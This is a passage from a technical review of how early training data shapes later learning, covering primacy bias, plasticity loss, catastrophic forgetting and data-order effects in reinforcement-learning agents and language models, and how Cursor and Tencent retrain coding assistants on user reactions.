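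In one of their experiments, β was 2,560 because the agent made ten updates per step, each on 256 transitions. Over a million steps, an agent with that β draws the hundredth transition about 23,600 times, the one from step 500,000 about 1,800 times, and the one from step 990,000 26 times.

Resets even out the draws among older transitions but not between older and newer ones, so Kang and colleagues are only partly right that resets can't cure the imbalance. The formula also counts draws that trained weights a later reset discarded. A network that starts afresh at step 800,000 will draw each of the 800,000 older transitions about 570 times by the end of the run, but the transition from step 900,000 only about 270 times. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, agents with resets still fitted the newest data poorly as training went on.

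Their solution makes older transitions less likely to be drawn. In that experiment, a transition's weight in the draw halved about every 6,900 steps until it reached a tenth of its original value, then stayed there. They set this floor because without it old transitions are almost never drawn, which hurts performance just as a smaller buffer would. They also added new layers to the critic during training, because these start out unaffected by the earliest data. On two tasks, the agent with both changes scored 53% and 27% higher than one with resets alone.

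### Overfitting or runaway predictions

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the priming test in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* and attributed its effect to a different cause. They collected 1,000 transitions on a simpler task, spinning an object with a robotic finger, and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. More priming delayed learning for longer, but recovery was usually possible. This shows that the effects of heavy priming need not be permanent, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the task was easier and training started with ten times as much data.

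They traced the damage to the critic, which learns partly from its own predictions. Its target for an action is the reward just received plus the future reward it predicts from the next situation. With so few transitions, that prediction often concerns an action the agent has never tried. If the prediction is too high, it raises the target, which raises the next prediction, which raises the next target. This loop can run on 1,000 stored transitions without new data, and the predictions climbed to absurdly high values.

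Hussing and colleagues doubt that overfitting is the main problem, because the critic was wrong even about the transitions it had trained on, which an overfitted critic would get right. They kept its predictions under control by scaling the features it computes them from to a fixed length. With this change, the agent began learning immediately, even after 100,000 priming updates. In broader tests, their method with 8 updates per step scored about as well as resets with 32. Combining the two worked better still, so runaway predictions were not the only problem.

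Two of their other findings bear on early inputs. First, in ordinary training with 32 updates per step, the predictions diverged at arbitrary times, not just at the beginning. Part of what looks like primacy may therefore be a failure that can occur whenever an agent trains too hard on too narrow a set of data, which is most common early on. Second, on a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, ordinary resets left the agent no better than random, because a new network can't learn much from a buffer that contains no good outcomes.

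### Inside a network that has stopped learning

Networks can lose plasticity without a critic or a feedback loop. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used a long series of tasks made from ImageNet, a database of labelled pictures. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was getting worse at learning. An earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model.

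A reinforcement-learning agent controlling a simulated ant improved for about 3 million steps. Its performance then collapsed, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. After 20 million steps, it failed at every attempt.

Three changes tend to accompany the decline. One is that units, the network's basic computing elements, go dormant, giving almost no output whatever the input. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight changed. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) explains that dormant units receive no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive them.

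Learning also slows as weights grow. *SingularClip* (2026) describes this effect in networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are scaled up together. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, so the next update is half as large. Since the weights are now twice as large, their relative change is a quarter of what it was before.

The last is a drop in the rank of the network's features, which is roughly the number of independent signals its units produce. When many units respond in nearly the same way, later layers have fewer distinct signals to use.

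None of these is a reliable measure of plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* cites work that found no consistent relationship between the size of a network's weights and its plasticity. *PRIME* (2026), a study of agents that control drones, found a higher rank in the agent with more dormant units, apparently because noise from those units inflated the measurement. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) conclude in *AltNet* that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown.

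Remedies can work even when the cause isn't settled. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which trains the network as usual but at each step also gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of its least-used units, leaving the rest alone, unlike a full reset. It performed best of all the methods on the ImageNet tasks. In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of picture, with five new kinds added at a time. By the end, a network trained the ordinary way was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed that deficit. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on reinforcement-learning agents for 400 million steps. The proportion of dormant units stayed nearly flat, but rose steadily under ordinary training.

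*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes two methods that choose units differently. One recycles units with little activity, and the other selects units with small gradients. Shrink-and-perturb, an older technique, pulls every weight slightly towards zero and adds a little noise. It reduced the loss of plasticity in the picture test but did not eliminate it.

Loss of plasticity gives early data only a limited advantage, because it doesn't protect what the network learned first. A network can forget its first task and also learn its two-thousandth poorly, in which case neither task has much influence.

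### Resetting without a collapse

A full reset makes an agent incompetent for a while. In a simulation this only wastes a few thousand steps, but in a live service the agent's mistakes during those steps might affect a customer or a passenger. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledged the problem and suggested training the new network for a time before letting it act.

AltNet, the method that Maheshwari and colleagues developed, does this with two networks. One acts while the other learns from the shared buffer. At fixed intervals the acting network hands over to the other, receives new random weights and starts learning in the background. An untrained network therefore never takes over from a trained one. The table shows average reward over the whole of training, which includes any collapses, across four robot tasks:

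| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet did almost as well when its two networks together were no bigger than SAC's one, so its advantage did not come from the extra network. In the single-update column, the effect of ordinary resets again depends on the task. They raised the four-legged robot's score from 377 to 568 but lowered the cheetah's from 616 to 530. When Maheshwari and colleagues stopped AltNet's resets after 400,000 steps, performance declined, so the benefit did not come only from removing the effects of the first experiences.

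Falzari and Sabatelli (2025), in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting*, avoid full resets. Their method adds random noise to the weights every ten updates, with less noise for weights that the network's output is more sensitive to. A weight with 16 times the sensitivity score gets half the noise. With this method, the four-legged robot scored 850, compared with 780 with resets and 650 with neither, and it learned without the sharp drops. In a swimming task, all three methods scored about the same, and by Falzari and Sabatelli's own measure there was no primacy bias to correct.

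### Priming a language model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, tried heavy priming on a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama language model. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. The model trained 200 times on one small batch of mathematics problems, then once on the rest of the data. Even after that, it was worse at mathematics than a model trained normally throughout. Direct preference optimisation has no critic, so runaway reward predictions can't explain the result.

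Resetting a language model to random weights would destroy it, because its buffer of preference data doesn't contain the enormous body of text from which it learned language. Liu and colleagues therefore return it part of the way to its state before preference training:

new weights = α × current weights + (1 − α) × initial weights

Reset Replay uses each batch three times, with a partial reset before each use. This reset is called shrink-and-perturb, though it pulls the weights towards a trained model rather than towards zero. The method also mixes the original answers with the model's new ones and gradually adds ordinary training on the best answers.

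At the default α of 0.5, each reset halves the weights' distance from their initial values. With three resets per batch, the changes made by one batch shrink to an eighth of their size during the next batch and to 1/64 during the one after, unless later training restores them. Recent batches therefore affect the reset weights much more than earlier ones, as in an exponential average. The resets apply to only one group of weights in each layer, because resetting whole layers gave worse results.

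Liu and colleagues varied α and measured the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set:

| α | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full return) | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| 0.25 | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| 0.75 | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| 1 (no reset) | 41.7 | 36.1 |

The partial reset alone therefore adds between one and two points at the default setting. A simpler alternative is a stronger penalty for drifting from a reference model's answers. Over six mathematics tests, Reset Replay averaged 28.4 on Llama, compared with 27.5 for the best such penalty. On a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, the averages were 39.9 and 39.6, a smaller difference than one more correct answer on a shorter test would make. Reset Replay raised the average score for three of five sizes of a newer Qwen model and lowered it for the other two.

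The internal measurements are also mixed. In the Llama model, ordinary preference training raised the share of dormant units from 7% to 59% over 200 steps, compared with 17% under Reset Replay. In the Qwen model, the share rose to 44% and then fell to 26% without a reset.

A language model's first experience is its original training on text, which can also hold it back. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They found that this training kept models close to their starting point, and that most of the improvement came on problems the models could already partly solve. Training only on hard problems helped a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solve some it had previously failed to solve, but prolonged training on them made it forget easier ones. The text a model learned from before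 release may therefore constrain a product built on it more than the product's first users do.

### How far priming resembles deployment

Heavy priming is much more extreme than normal practice. Nikishin and colleagues made 1,000 updates per transition, compared with SAC's default of one and their own high setting of 32. They said that nobody would train a practical system this way, and Hussing and colleagues call the test an artificial worst case. Liu and colleagues used one batch 200 times, where the standard procedure uses it once. A service that trains only once on each new batch of user reactions is at the low end of this range, where the evidence for primacy is weakest.

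The danger is greater when a new product has few users and its developer makes many passes over a small first dataset to get the most out of it. The developer can limit this danger by waiting for more data or making fewer passes. Damage can also occur in more ordinary settings, with far fewer than a thousand updates per transition. SAC's score was 40% lower with 32 updates per step than with 1.

The priming tests also don't show whether the timing of heavy training matters, because they vary only how much an agent trains on its early data. Researchers could test this by giving one copy of an agent 100,000 updates on 100 transitions at the start and another copy the same training halfway through. Neither Nikishin and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues made this comparison. If the training harmed both copies equally, the cause would be narrow, repetitive training at any stage, and first users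 would matter only because their data is scarce.

Whether an operator can undo the damage depends on what it has kept. The failing agent's experience was enough to train a good replacement because all of it was still in the buffer. Maheshwari and colleagues also tried ordinary resets with an algorithm that discards its data after use, and performance collapsed after each reset. A company that deletes user data after training, for privacy or to save money, could only go back to its old checkpoints.

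## Language models trained on one dataset after another

After a company deletes the user data it trained a model on, that data can still affect the model in two ways. The model may retain what it learned from the data. The data may also change how well the model learns from later data, even when the model no longer shows any sign of what it learned first. Researchers test for the first effect by testing the model again on an old task, and for the second by training it on a new one.

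### How much a model forgets

Training on a new dataset adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on that data. The same weights also produce its answers to everything it learned before, and the new training doesn't penalise mistakes on old tasks, so catastrophic forgetting can happen.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, measured the loss in a version of the Qwen3 language model with 600 million weights. They fine-tuned it, which means training a finished model further, on one task after another, and tested it on all the tasks at the end. Each task had 1,000 training examples. The main remedy they studied is replay, which brings stored examples of old tasks back into training on new ones. Their replay methods stored 2% of each task's data, or about 20 examples. The scores below are averages over all tasks in a series and over several task orders:

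| Training | 5 classification tasks | Longer series of 15 tasks | 15 text-generation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| With simple replay | 65.8 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| With FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| All tasks at once | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

The last row is a rough upper limit, because a model trained on all the tasks at once has no earlier tasks to forget. Simple replay closed 62% to 70% of the gap to that limit, and FOREVER closed 80% to 85%.

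FOREVER differs from simple replay mainly in its timing. It replays old examples often at the start of a new task, when the weights are changing fastest, and less often as they settle. During replay it also penalises the weights for moving away from their values at the end of the previous task. With the generation tasks in one order, and the same amount of replay each time, replay at widening intervals scored 42.5, compared with 40.9 at even intervals and 37.2 at narrowing ones.

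Forgetting also depends on the tasks. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned four chat models on different series of tasks. The table shows how many points the average score on the trained tasks fell between the end of each task and the end of the series:

| Model | Classification tasks | Generation tasks |
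|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | −0.7 (a rise) | 7.9 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.9 | 7.5 |

The generation scores started much lower, so the difference is larger in relative terms than in points. Llama 3 lost about 25% of its generation score (28.3 to 21.1) but less than 2% of its classification score.

Some lost abilities returned with further training. On a test of counting objects, the smaller Llama 2 model fell to 67% of its original score after two tasks in one series, then rose to 122% after two more. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models forget mostly because they apply the wrong internal function to a prompt, and less because new training overwrites the right one.

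### Forgotten answers and lost information

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the output head, the last layer of the network, which turns its internal signals into a choice of words. They trained three language models on one task after another, froze everything except the head, and retrained the head on the old tasks. After plain sequential training, the average score was 11.1. Retraining the head raised it to 74.7, compared with 96.4 for training on all tasks at once. For models trained with replay, or with distillation, in which a network learns to match another network's outputs, retraining the head closed 96% to 99% of the gap.

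The rest of the network had sometimes lost information too. On one dataset, where the task is to identify how two things named in a sentence are related, the plainly trained models still fell about 44 points short with a new head. Retraining the head on old tasks also requires their data, and Kim and colleagues present it as a diagnostic rather than a method for practical use. But a version that retrained the head only once, with roughly one stored example per class, still raised the score of a 1-billion-weight Llama model by 23.8 points on average.

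An operator therefore can't assume that the effects of bad early data are gone just because the model's answers no longer show them. The information may still be in the weights, and later training could make it reappear.

### The same data in a different order

Jiang and colleagues compared series made of different tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of order from the effect of content. Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026), in *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, report that the final accuracy of one strong replay method had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across 120 orders of the same tasks. So although replay reduces forgetting, task order can still affect final accuracy.

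Trying every order of ten tasks would take more than 3.6 million training runs. Nag and colleagues instead split the tasks into small groups, try every order within each group, and merge the best result into a second model that changes more slowly. Groups of three, three and four tasks need 36 runs. Across several existing methods, the method cut the standard deviation by 33% to 68% on a set of handwritten digits, and by roughly 33% to 38% on a text dataset and a dataset of linked documents. An operator who used it on live data would have to hold back each batch until its group was complete.

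A spread of scores doesn't show whether early or late data has more influence. For clearer evidence, Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on the same problems written in two incompatible conventions. Chen varied only the order, from switching convention at every step to finishing one convention before starting the other, and measured the share of the model's answers that followed one particular convention.

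The result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers often let it fall towards zero by the end of training. With a falling rate, nine of the ten orders gave shares between 41% and 49%, so the model used both conventions about equally. The tenth order, which put one convention entirely before the other, gave 87%. With a constant rate, the shares from the eight intermediate orders spanned 22 percentage points, compared with about 4 with a falling rate.

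At a constant learning rate, the last block of data makes full-sized changes to the weights that no later training dilutes. A falling rate makes the last updates tiny, so the final weights average over many blocks. This averaging can't help when one convention fills the whole second half of training. Chen describes that case of recency as a slow alternation that stops at its widest swing, just after a long stretch on one convention.

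The order changed the form of the model's answers, much like a coding assistant's preference for tabs or spaces, but hardly changed which problems it could solve. Its accuracies under the two conventions added up to nearly the same total, within 9.7%, in every order. Naming the convention in the prompt removed almost all of the order effect. A second Qwen model also showed the large swing and the benefit of naming the convention, but it didn't meet the criterion Chen had set in advance for the intermediate orders.

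### A trace of when the model learned something

A model trained on one dataset after another can also retain information about their order. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias so the model couldn't draw on what it had already learned about that person, and divided the people into six groups. They trained the model on one group at a time, making five passes through each group's data.

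They then asked the model about each alias with a question not used in training, and recorded its activations, the numbers its units produce while processing a prompt. In a suitable two-dimensional view, the six groups' average activations lay along a straight line in the order of training.

To test whether individual aliases carried the same information, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input. On aliases it had not been trained on, a probe distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Groups closer together in the training order were harder to tell apart. When all six groups were mixed from the start, the probes did no better than guessing.

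The trace mostly reflects when the model last trained on each group. When the model trained on one of the older groups again, that group moved to the recent end of the line. Training three times as much on a group also moved it toward that end.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues next trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. Nothing in this training distinguished old groups from new ones, but probes could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Accuracy fell mostly in the first few passes, then stayed nearly flat. Recency alone can't explain the remaining difference, because by then the model had seen every group equally recently.

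The trace counts as path dependence in the weights, but it needn't affect behaviour. In a two-group version, the model could state which group a new alias came from with 80% accuracy, but only after further training on that question. Nobody has shown that models use the information without such training. Individual examples also left a much weaker trace than people did. Probes were only about 60% accurate at detecting whether the model had seen a particular question, and mixed training erased that signal completely.

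### When early training hinders later learning

The FOREVER results are weak evidence of the second effect. Feng and colleagues also reported how far each score fell between the end of training on a task and the end of the series. Adding that drop back gives the average score just after learning, which on the generation tasks is 33.8 for plain sequential training and 47.8 with simple replay. That 14-point gap, present before the model had time to forget, is about half of replay's 26-point advantage at the end of the series. Plain sequential training may have made later tasks harder to learn, though the replayed examples may also have taught the model something useful for those tasks.

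Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, define a measure of the effect called primacy sensitivity. It compares two copies of a model that share the same second phase of training, mostly on a target dataset. One copy spends the first phase on the target data as well, and the other spends it on something else:

Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [ℓ(other data first, t) − ℓ(target first, t)]

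Here N is the number of weights, t is the number of training steps, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error on the target data. The definition takes the limit of very long training, so it excludes temporary delays. A positive Δ is a form of lock-in, because the gap remains however much target data arrives.

Harwani and Zheng first measured it in small networks that classify pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters. For the first 30,000 updates, one copy of each network trained on correct labels and the other on random ones. Both copies then trained for another 120,000 updates, with correct labels for three quarters of them and a new set of random labels for the rest.

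Narrow networks first trained on random labels ended up clearly less accurate than those first trained on correct ones. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider, and almost disappeared in the widest. The narrow networks had enough capacity to learn the task, since those that started on correct labels learned it well. Those that started on random labels had largely forgotten them by the end, so the early data still hindered them after they had mostly stopped reproducing it.

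One possible reason is that narrow networks have to reuse their units. The units that responded most strongly to the random-label data and the units that were later most active on the real task overlapped more in narrow networks than in wider ones. This is only a correlation, and among the very most active units the overlap rose again in larger networks.

### English first or English second

The next experiments used language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. For the first half of training, each model read either English or one of four other kinds of text: computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model read a mixture of 75% English and 25% of the other text. At all three sizes and with all four other kinds of text, the models that started on English ended up predicting English better than those that started on the other text.

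The English-first models also read far more English. The shares below follow from Harwani and Zheng's training schedule. The last row is for their remedy, Exposure Therapy, which mixes some of the late data into early training:

| Training | English in first half | English in second half | English overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other text first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
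| Other text first, with Exposure Therapy | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

The gap could come from the amount of English rather than the order, since a model that reads 2.3 times as much English should predict it better whatever the order. Harwani and Zheng answer that each half was largely long enough for training to converge, meaning that the loss had nearly stopped falling. If so, more English would have added little, and the gap would come from the order.

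That argument is weakest for the largest model. It was trained on about 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, little more than one byte per weight, and could probably have learned more from further English even if its loss was falling slowly. Researchers could settle this by continuing to train the other-first models until they had been trained on as much English as the English-first ones. The picture experiments are stronger evidence for an effect of order, because the copy that started on the target received only a third more updates on it than the other copy did.

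The language-model runs also don't show whether larger models are less affected, because Harwani and Zheng gave the larger models more data to keep them all short of capacity. The picture experiments changed only the width.

Exposure Therapy gives each planned batch a 30% chance of being replaced by a batch from a fixed sample of the English data. The sample is a tenth of the English corpus and is also included in the second half of training. The method lowered the English loss in every combination Harwani and Zheng tested, and also lowered the combined loss on English and the other text. In separate tests on small text classifiers, those with the least capacity needed a rate of 20% to 30% to recover nine tenths of the accuracy of a target-first model, while larger ones needed lower rates.

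Here too, order and amount change together. Exposure Therapy raises the English share from 37.5% to 56%, which brings the two kinds of text close to an even split. The combined test weighted them equally, so a more even mix might improve the result regardless of when the extra English was added. A fair comparison would add the same amount of English to the second half only.

Developers usually train on general English first and add code and mathematics later. Exposure Therapy generally helped in that order too. But when Harwani and Zheng removed all English from the second half of training in models with 100 million weights, early exposure made little difference to code and mathematics. It still helped with German and Finnish, which have less in common with English than code and mathematics do, and the models forgot less of the English they had trained on first.

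### Plasticity and the size of the model

Long training can make a language model slower to learn, even when the order of the data stays the same. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding vocabulary tables, on eight languages in rotation. Each turn lasted 5 billion tokens (word fragments), far more text than Harwani and Zheng's largest model was trained on in its entire run.

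After each full rotation, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese for 5 billion tokens and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. At first, training on other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese faster. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% on this measure. Eventually, every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest did so straight after the first rotation, while one with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens.

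The turning point followed a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token turns before the decline starts, and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train on about 77% more tokens before the decline starts. The formula predicts that the decline starts after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Both models are much larger than those tested, but the predictions are consistent with earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that 1-billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training.

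Three of the smaller models also trained on all eight languages mixed together, and they lost plasticity too. After 475 billion mixed tokens, a model with 27 million weights learned Vietnamese more slowly than at its first test. When it trained on one language at a time, this happened after 320 billion tokens. Abrupt changes in the data seem to speed up the loss without being necessary for it. A late dataset can therefore be at a disadvantage because so much training came before it, whatever that training contained.

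None of the usual internal signs explained the decline. Weights tended to get larger and dormant units to accumulate, but in the model with 12 million weights, performance kept falling after the share of dormant units stopped rising.

### Pretraining as the first experience

For a chatbot or coding assistant, the longest early phase is pretraining, the original training on a huge body of text. Nguyen and colleagues argued that this phase limits what models gain from later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. They tested this explanation in a small network whose pretraining they controlled.

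A network learned to recognise digits from a dataset in which some digits were common and others rare, then trained on rewards for correct answers. The more uneven the original dataset, the longer the network took to master the rare digits, and the fewer of its weights changed. During reward training, the pretrained network lost coverage (the range of cases it could solve at least once in several attempts), but a network that started from random weights did not.

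Researchers checked how far training had moved large models from their starting points. They predicted each model's behavior by assuming that its outputs changed linearly with its weights, an approximation that works only near the starting point. The predictions were very close for four models trained with verifiable rewards, with a divergence of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models trained to copy example answers, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9.

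They also trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on easy problems, hard problems or both, and measured the percentage of test problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts:

| Training problems | Olympiad problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 94.3 |
| Easy and hard | 67.9 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 94.5 |

The differences are small. Longer training on hard problems made the model forget easier ones, but it also let the model solve more of the problems it had previously failed. Pretraining had slowed this learning but not prevented it, so this isn't lock-in in the strict sense. Some of the slowness would occur even without primacy, because a problem that the model fails on every attempt earns no reward, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

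### How a model can forget early data and still be shaped by it

An update to a model's weights changes both its current answers and how it will respond to future training. Later updates can reverse the change in its answers without reversing the change in how it responds to training. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, traced part of this to the output head. Corrections for the model's errors reach the rest of the network through the head, so a change in the head can weaken some of them.

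In one experiment, a language model was trained on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research, and tested at intervals. As training went on, the model's output head passed back weaker corrections for unrelated tasks in mathematics, programming and general questions, while corrections for medical text didn't decline in the same way. Later checkpoints also learned the unrelated tasks more slowly, but not the medical text. Resetting the head to its original state before a new task restored part of the lost speed, and helped most on tasks where the corrections had weakened most. Resetting the last four layers as well helped only slightly more.

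Kim and colleagues retrained the head to recover old answers, and Ren and colleagues restored it to speed up new learning, so the head matters for both effects. In Harwani and Zheng's picture experiments, the networks kept a separate head for the random labels, so whatever hindered later learning must have been in the layers the two tasks shared.

Ren and colleagues also distinguish between sudden damage to old behaviour, which a few new examples can cause if they contradict the model's confident predictions, and gradual damage, which can build up from many individually harmless examples. For instance, a model trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems slowly starts writing explanations when it should answer a multiple-choice question with a letter. Leaving out the most contradictory tokens reduced the sudden damage and changed the mathematics score by at most 2.6 points, but had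 little effect on the gradual damage. Using a different answer format for the new training preserved much more of the old behaviour.

### A stream of user data

A model that a company keeps retraining on its users' reactions will usually reflect recent users more than early ones. The first users' preferences fade unless later users share them or the company replays old data. Large chat models forget some tasks less than others, so the fading may be uneven. For example, a preferred writing style might fade sooner than the ability to sort requests.

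Replay can bring back the influence of early users, and how much depends on which data is stored. Suppose 1,000 people use a product in its first month and 100,000 in its twelfth, each producing the same amount of data. If the company stores 2% of each month's data, every user counts equally in the replayed sample. If it stores the same number of examples from each month, a first-month user counts 100 times as much as a twelfth-month user.

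Data from the hours just before a new checkpoint can also have too much influence. If the company trains at a constant learning rate and the latest data comes mostly from one region or one large customer, the checkpoint may take on that group's habits. Shuffling data over a longer period and lowering the learning rate before each release would reduce this effect. Where users want different things, such as British or American spelling, the company can state the preference in the prompt instead of training it into the weights.

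The first users' data is less likely to limit what the model can learn later, because there is little of it compared with the pretraining data, unless the company trains on it many times. The risk is greatest for small models. By Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' formula, a model with 1 billion weights that has read several trillion tokens could already be losing plasticity when it is released. The company can check by repeating their Vietnamese test with its own task. Every few months, it would train a copy of the current checkpoint on material the model has never seen, and compare how fast it learns with how fast an earlier checkpoint learns.

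If the company expects a new kind of user later, such as Finnish speakers or lawyers, it can include some of their material in a warm-up period at the start, as in Exposure Therapy. This may help most when that material is unlike the rest of the training data.

Removing an early influence completely is harder than letting it fade. To be sure of removing both the content of bad data and its effect on later learning, a company has to go back to a checkpoint from before that data arrived and retrain on the good data that came after it.

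## Coding assistants and chatbots retrained on their users' reactions

A company can return to an earlier checkpoint only if it notices that a later one is worse. Noticing is harder when the model changes several times a day and users' reactions are both the training data and the main measure of success. Cursor retrains two models this way. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer carries out larger requests.

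### From a keystroke to a new checkpoint

Cursor Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of its reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which equals p − 0.25. Training therefore encourages suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time and discourages the rest.

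The training method, a policy gradient, lets the model act partly at random, then makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The calculation is valid only for actions that the current model chose, so after each update Cursor has to release the new checkpoint and collect fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and almost all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

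Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for Composer. In each five-hour cycle, the engineers turn billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint into rewards, and use these to adjust all the weights. They then test the new checkpoint, including on the company's own CursorBench, and release it if they find no significant regressions. In a comparison on live users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

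Old reactions drop out of the data, so both loops favour recent users, as training on one dataset after another usually does. A new major version can discard the earlier training altogether. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* states that training for that version started from Kimi K2.5, an open model, so it did not start from Composer 1.5's weights. Early reactions could still matter if they led engineers to change the reward or the data. Cursor has not published any test that reran either loop with different first users or with the same reactions in a different order.

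### Suggestions that nobody sees

When Tab makes no suggestion, the user has nothing to accept or reject. Suppose its first users are experts who accept suggested code comments only 10% of the time, while later users would accept them 40% of the time. Training on the first group correctly teaches the model to stop suggesting comments. When the second group arrives, the model suggests so few comments that their reactions provide almost no evidence that users now want them.

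Random sampling can correct this, but slowly. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for comments, the logarithm of the odds of showing one. If q is the chance of showing a comment when one would fit, each round changes that number in proportion to q(1 − q)(p − 0.25). With p at 40%, the average change is in the right direction, but it is tiny when q is small:

| Starting chance of showing a comment | Shown per 10,000 opportunities at first | Time to return to a 50% chance |
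|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | Baseline |
| 1% | 100 | 8 times as long |
| 0.1% | 10 | 76 times as long |
| 0 | None | Never |

If a comment would fit one request in 10,000, Tab would have 40,000 opportunities a day to show one. With a 0.1% chance of doing so each time, it would show 40 comments a day, or about three per round, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Forced exploration, like the news app's random 5%, would keep the chance from falling that low. Reactions to similar suggestions might also bring comments back, because the same weights handle both. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often Tab shows suggestions it rates as unlikely to succeed, so nobody outside the company can estimate how quickly it would recover.

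A separate filter with a fixed cut-off is riskier. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot used a small model to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. If a company retrained such a filter only on suggestions that users saw, a type of suggestion it had wrongly scored at 10% could stay hidden for good.

Tencent's assistant CodeBuddy also learns from code that it didn't suggest. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that CodeBuddy records the code on either side of the cursor at each request. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes that code, it treats whatever is now between the two pieces as the right answer. A second language model trims this to the part that would have been useful at the time, and CodeBuddy's model trains on the result. A comment that a programmer typed by hand would therefore count as evidence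 for suggesting comments.

The training data also includes cases where the right answer is to suggest nothing. With too many of these, the model made too few suggestions. With 50,000 examples, the best mix was one such case for every ten with code.

Tencent Cloud's own developers accepted 25.7% of the model's suggestions at first and 35.7% five months later. The model's share of the code they wrote also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the higher acceptance rate did not come only from offering fewer suggestions. The main training set stayed at 50,000 examples, which suggests that the gain came from better data preparation rather than more data.

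The model trained on staff data raised acceptance among external users from 25.0% to 37.6%, so learning from staff first evidently didn't make it worse for them. But Dong and colleagues don't report comparing it with a model trained on external users' code, or testing whether the order of the data mattered.

### Broken tool calls and clarifying questions

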